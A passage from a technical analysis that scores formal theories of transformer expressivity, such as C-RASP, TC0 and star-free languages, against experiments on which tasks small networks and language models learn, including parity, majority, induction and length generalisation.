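At a fixed size, C-RASP and star-free languages clearly beat the trivial rule, AC0 and bounded prefix communication beat it by one task, and TC0 does worse. On longer inputs, C-RASP is the only one of the theories covering all 16 tasks to beat the trivial rule, and no theory beats it for language models.

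Sensitivity does worst in the original table, which scores it out of all 19 tasks even though it applies only to functions of bits. On the nine tasks it covers, it gets 6 right, while always answering "hard" would get 4. On longer inputs it gets 5 of 6 right, while always answering "hard" gets 2. Sensitivity labels only one task hard, though, so this tests one positive prediction and several defaults.

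### Why "hard" predictions do better

Pooling all seven theories shows how much more reliable the "hard" labels are:

| | Same size | Longer inputs | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hard" labels that were right | 34 of 40 (85%) | 27 of 34 (79%) | 38 of 40 (95%) |
| Tasks that turned out hard | 58% | 63% | 88% |
| "Easy" labels that were right | 47 of 83 (57%) | 33 of 68 (49%) | 11 of 69 (16%) |
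| Tasks that turned out easy | 42% | 38% | 12% |

Part of the gap comes from the mix of outcomes. Almost every task was hard for language models, so a "hard" label was almost always right. At a fixed size, the "hard" labels are informative, since they were right 27 percentage points more often than the share of hard tasks. The "easy" labels were right 15 points more often than the share of easy tasks. These percentages also count some predictions twice, because TC0 and massively parallel computation agree on the label for every task.

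The rest of the gap arises because a theory gets credit for excluding a task that turns out hard, even if the task is hard for an unrelated reason. A task turns out hard if the architecture can't express a solution, the training data and steps aren't enough to find one, or the position encoding doesn't suit the task.

The clearest case is parity, where the networks got only 49.7% to 59.1% of their own training examples right, even on eight-bit strings with 65,536 examples. There are only 256 such strings, so each occurred about 256 times, and memorising the answers would have been enough. C-RASP, AC0 and star-free languages all exclude parity, but they all allow a table of 256 answers. Altabaa and colleagues suspect that sensitivity comes closest to the real mechanism. However, the sensitivity theorem concerns long strings, and some of Hahn and Rofin's transformers learned parity on 25 bits.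 At eight bits, the short training run may matter more than sensitivity.

Finding an edge in a list looks similar. The task is hard according to star-free languages and C-RASP, and the small networks failed when trained only on the final answer. Altabaa and colleagues then put the query before the list and labelled each edge by whether it matched the query. With these changes, the networks solved the task at every size except 128, where the best run reached 87%. A small transformer can evidently do the lookup, though the new order may have helped as well as the extra labels.

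For brackets with one type and unlimited nesting, networks trained on 256 pairs failed at that size, while one network trained on at most 32 pairs succeeded at every size up to 256. The successful network had no position encoding apart from a marker at the start, while the others used rotary encoding. The successful network was one of five runs in one of 27 configurations, so the "easy" grade depends on an extensive search.

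Training failures affect the ranking of the theories. C-RASP leads star-free languages by one task at a fixed size because it predicts that two-hop and three-hop induction are hard. The four-layer networks solved two-hop induction only on inputs of eight symbols and never solved three-hop induction. But Sanford and his co-authors had trained four-layer networks to follow up to four hops through 100 tokens. If better-trained networks also solved both tasks at size 256, C-RASP would drop to 14 of 19 and star-free languages would rise to 17. Also, the proof that *k*-hop induction is outside C-RASP requires an alphabet of at least *k* + 3 symbols. The experiments used four, so the proof covers only the one-hop task.

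### Majority and one-hop induction

A wrong "hard" label is more informative than a wrong "easy" one, because a network can fail at a task through bad training but cannot succeed at one it is unable to express. Majority is the clearest example. Star-free languages, AC0 and bounded prefix communication all exclude it, yet the small networks learned it at every size and kept their accuracy on inputs eight times longer than any in training.

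Star-free languages and AC0 exclude the task because they model hard attention. Bounded prefix communication excludes it because the count of 1s eventually needs more than any fixed number of bits. At size 256, however, the count needs only eight bits.

C-RASP handles the majority task but is the only one of the seven theories to exclude one-hop induction. The small networks learned one-hop induction at a fixed size, and 5 of the 27 configurations also solved it on longer inputs. C-RASP models each attention head as a plain average over all positions so far, and Altabaa and colleagues conclude that it lacks content-dependent attention, in which a position's query determines what it attends to.

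Their proof suggests a narrower diagnosis for this task. With only four symbols, a program could keep separate counts for each possible query, but it cannot find the *most recent* occurrence. The proof would turn any C-RASP program for induction into one that recognises whether a string contains two *b*s with only *e*s between them, which C-RASP is known to be unable to do. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an extended C-RASP that can look at neighbouring positions implements a version of induction that predicts from the frequency of earlier continuations and ignores which came last. Relative position encodings, which give a head each token's distance, worked for the one-hop task, as this diagnosis would suggest.

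### How much a query saves

Content-dependent attention matters more clearly when the number of possible queries is large. Suppose a text lists 2<sup>m</sup> items, each with its own *m*-bit key and a value of +1 or −1, and then gives one of the keys. The network has to report that item's value. Altabaa and colleagues prove three things about this task:

1. One soft-attention head solves it with vectors of *m* + 2 numbers.
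2. Every C-RASP program for it needs at least 2<sup>m</sup>/log<sub>2</sub>(2<sup>m</sup> + 1) separate counts.
3. If all attention is uniform, a network with *D* layers and *p*-bit numbers needs a width of at least

$$\frac{2^m}{D(p+m)}$$

For 1,024 items, the head needs 12 numbers and the program needs at least 103 counts. For about a million items, the head needs 22 numbers and the program needs more than 52,000 counts.

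The head compares the query with every key and lowers an item's score for each bit that differs, which divides the item's attention weight by 3*m* per bit. The matching item then gets at least 41% of the attention, and all the other items together get less than 17%. The query token gets as much as the matching item but has a value of zero, so the sign of the average is always the sign of the right value.

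The lower bound for C-RASP works like the argument about Faye's list. The counts a program has before it reads the query must be enough to answer any query. Any two of the 2<sup>L</sup> ways to assign values to *L* = 2<sup>m</sup> items differ on some query, so they must produce different counts. A program with *s* counts, each between 0 and *L*, has at most (*L* + 1)<sup>s</sup> combinations, so *s* must be at least *L*/log<sub>2</sub>(*L* + 1).

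The separation is consistent with Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang's proof that C-RASP depth exactly matches transformer depth. Their result preserves the number of layers but allows the program to become exponentially larger than the network. The separation shows that this growth cannot be avoided in general.

In a matching experiment, networks with soft attention were 100% accurate in every run with 4 to 64 items. Networks restricted to uniform attention fell to about 55% at 64 items, close to guessing, even with four layers and a width of 256. The theorem can't explain this failure, because for 16-bit numbers it requires a width of at least 64/(4 × 22), which is less than one. Altabaa and colleagues' program for the task uses 64 counts, which fit in a network of width 256. They acknowledge that uniform attention may also make the task harder to learn, which seems to be the main explanation at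 this size.

The same caution applies to indexed lookup, which is hard according to C-RASP when the range of positions grows with the input. The lower bound is only 32 counts for 256 bits, and the same argument gives 96 for the experiment's eight-symbol alphabet. Any fixed program must fail on long enough inputs, but the networks' success at 256 does not show that they do anything a moderately large C-RASP program could not.

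### Pretrained models and reasoning

Without reasoning, the language models could reliably check only whether all bits are 1 and whether an edge is in a list. They managed majority and indexed lookup on short inputs but not on long ones, although four-layer networks had learned both. They also found edges in lists of 128, a task the small networks had failed to learn from final answers alone. An architectural limit should apply to both kinds of model, so these differences must come largely from training, the way text is split into tokens, or size.

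These results look worse for bounded prefix communication than those of the original study. Schnabel and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini succeeded on tasks that their theory classifies as easy and failed on hard ones, even fairly small ones. In the newer test, all six of the theory's "hard" predictions were right, but only 2 of its 11 "easy" predictions were. The theory limits communication but not local computation, so it classifies every regular language as easy, including parity and even the word problem of S5.

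Altabaa and colleagues also gave GPT-5 the same prompts with medium reasoning effort, and it solved most task settings up to size 128, including parity. The exceptions were brackets, binary addition and the AND of three looked-up bits. The bracket task required a list of the legal next symbols after every prefix, and the researchers think this format probably caused the failures there. On binary addition, between 3% and 25% of GPT-5's responses ran out of tokens, depending on the input format. Leaving those out would raise accuracy by up to 58 percentage points at intermediate sizes but would not change any grade. The gain from reasoning fits the theory of chain of thought, but the comparison does not show whether it came from extra serial steps or from methods that GPT-5 learned to use only when writing them out.

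### C-RASP and longer inputs

C-RASP's best result against the trivial rule on new data comes from an earlier experiment on length generalisation. Huang and colleagues found programs for 13 of 17 regular languages in an existing benchmark and proved that none exist for the other four. They trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. The transformers succeeded on the 13 languages with programs and failed on the other four. A rule that always answered "hard" would have been right about four of the 17 languages, and one that always answered "easy" would have been right about 13.

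The other evidence supports the same conclusion. In the experiments of *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, the pattern held across training runs and when networks trained on strings of up to 200 symbols were tested on strings of up to 500. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) points out that TC0 cannot make these distinctions, because it contains a group of tasks on which length generalisation varies widely.

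Huang and colleagues also prove a theorem connecting C-RASP with training. The learner in the theorem sees the correct answers for all inputs up to length *n*/2 and chooses nearly the simplest transformer that fits them, by a measure that penalises large weights, extra layers and attention between distant positions. If a C-RASP program of the right kind exists, then for large enough *n* the chosen transformer is also correct up to length *n*. C-RASP therefore partly describes which solutions a learner would choose, which may be why it predicts generalisation better than a pure limit on expressivity does.

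The theorem doesn't rule out success on other tasks, and it covers only networks with absolute position encodings or none. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) pairs each of these two cases with its own version of C-RASP. Altabaa and colleagues used only the version without positional information, but graded the best of nine position encodings. The success of relative encodings on one-hop induction therefore counts against C-RASP in their table, even though the theorem doesn't cover relative encodings.

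C-RASP's other two errors on longer inputs are on tasks involving brackets with limited nesting, which it labels easy. The weak point here is the theorem's condition of "large enough *n*", for which Huang and colleagues give no practical figure. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) discusses a similar conflict over variants of parity that have C-RASP programs, and suggests that transformers might generalise only after training on an astronomically large sample. That would reconcile the theorem with the failures, but it would also make an "easy" label useless for predicting what a network learns from the 8,192 examples in Altabaa and colleagues' test.

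### Upper bounds as yes-or-no predictors

A score of 10 out of 19 is unfair to the theorem about TC0. Given standard conjectures, the theorem excludes only the two path-finding tasks, and networks failed both in every test. It doesn't imply that networks will succeed on the other 17. No result in the comparison contradicts any of the proved bounds. The networks that learned majority used soft attention, so they don't violate a limit on hard attention, and a failed training run can't refute a proof that suitable weights exist. Even the two correct exclusions only weakly support the theorem, because small networks already failed on graphs of eight points, where a limit on growing inputs doesn't apply.

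For an optimality explanation, however, the yes-or-no reading is appropriate. An analyst who uses TC0 as the set of feasible programs predicts that the network behaves like the best function in TC0, and so has perfect accuracy on 17 of the 19 tasks. The small networks reached the threshold on eight. This result is consistent with the theorem, but it contradicts the explanation unless the analyst adds a constraint on what training can find.

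The total score also combines two kinds of error that affect an optimality explanation differently. When a network fails at a task inside the class, the class may still be a correct outer limit, and a learnability constraint can account for the shortfall. But a network that succeeds at a task outside the class has outperformed its supposed optimum, and no additional constraint can fix that. TC0 and massively parallel computation had no errors of this second kind in any test. C-RASP had two in the fixed-size test, on indexed lookup and one-hop induction, and one in each of the other tests.

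An analyst could avoid the error on indexed lookup by allowing C-RASP programs up to a stated size at each input length, just as circuits are limited in depth and size. The analyst would have to derive that size from the network's width and precision before the test. Choosing C-RASP because it scored highest of the seven theories would repeat the problem of fitting the constraint to the behaviour, especially since its lead over star-free languages depends on two induction tasks that other researchers' networks have partly learned.
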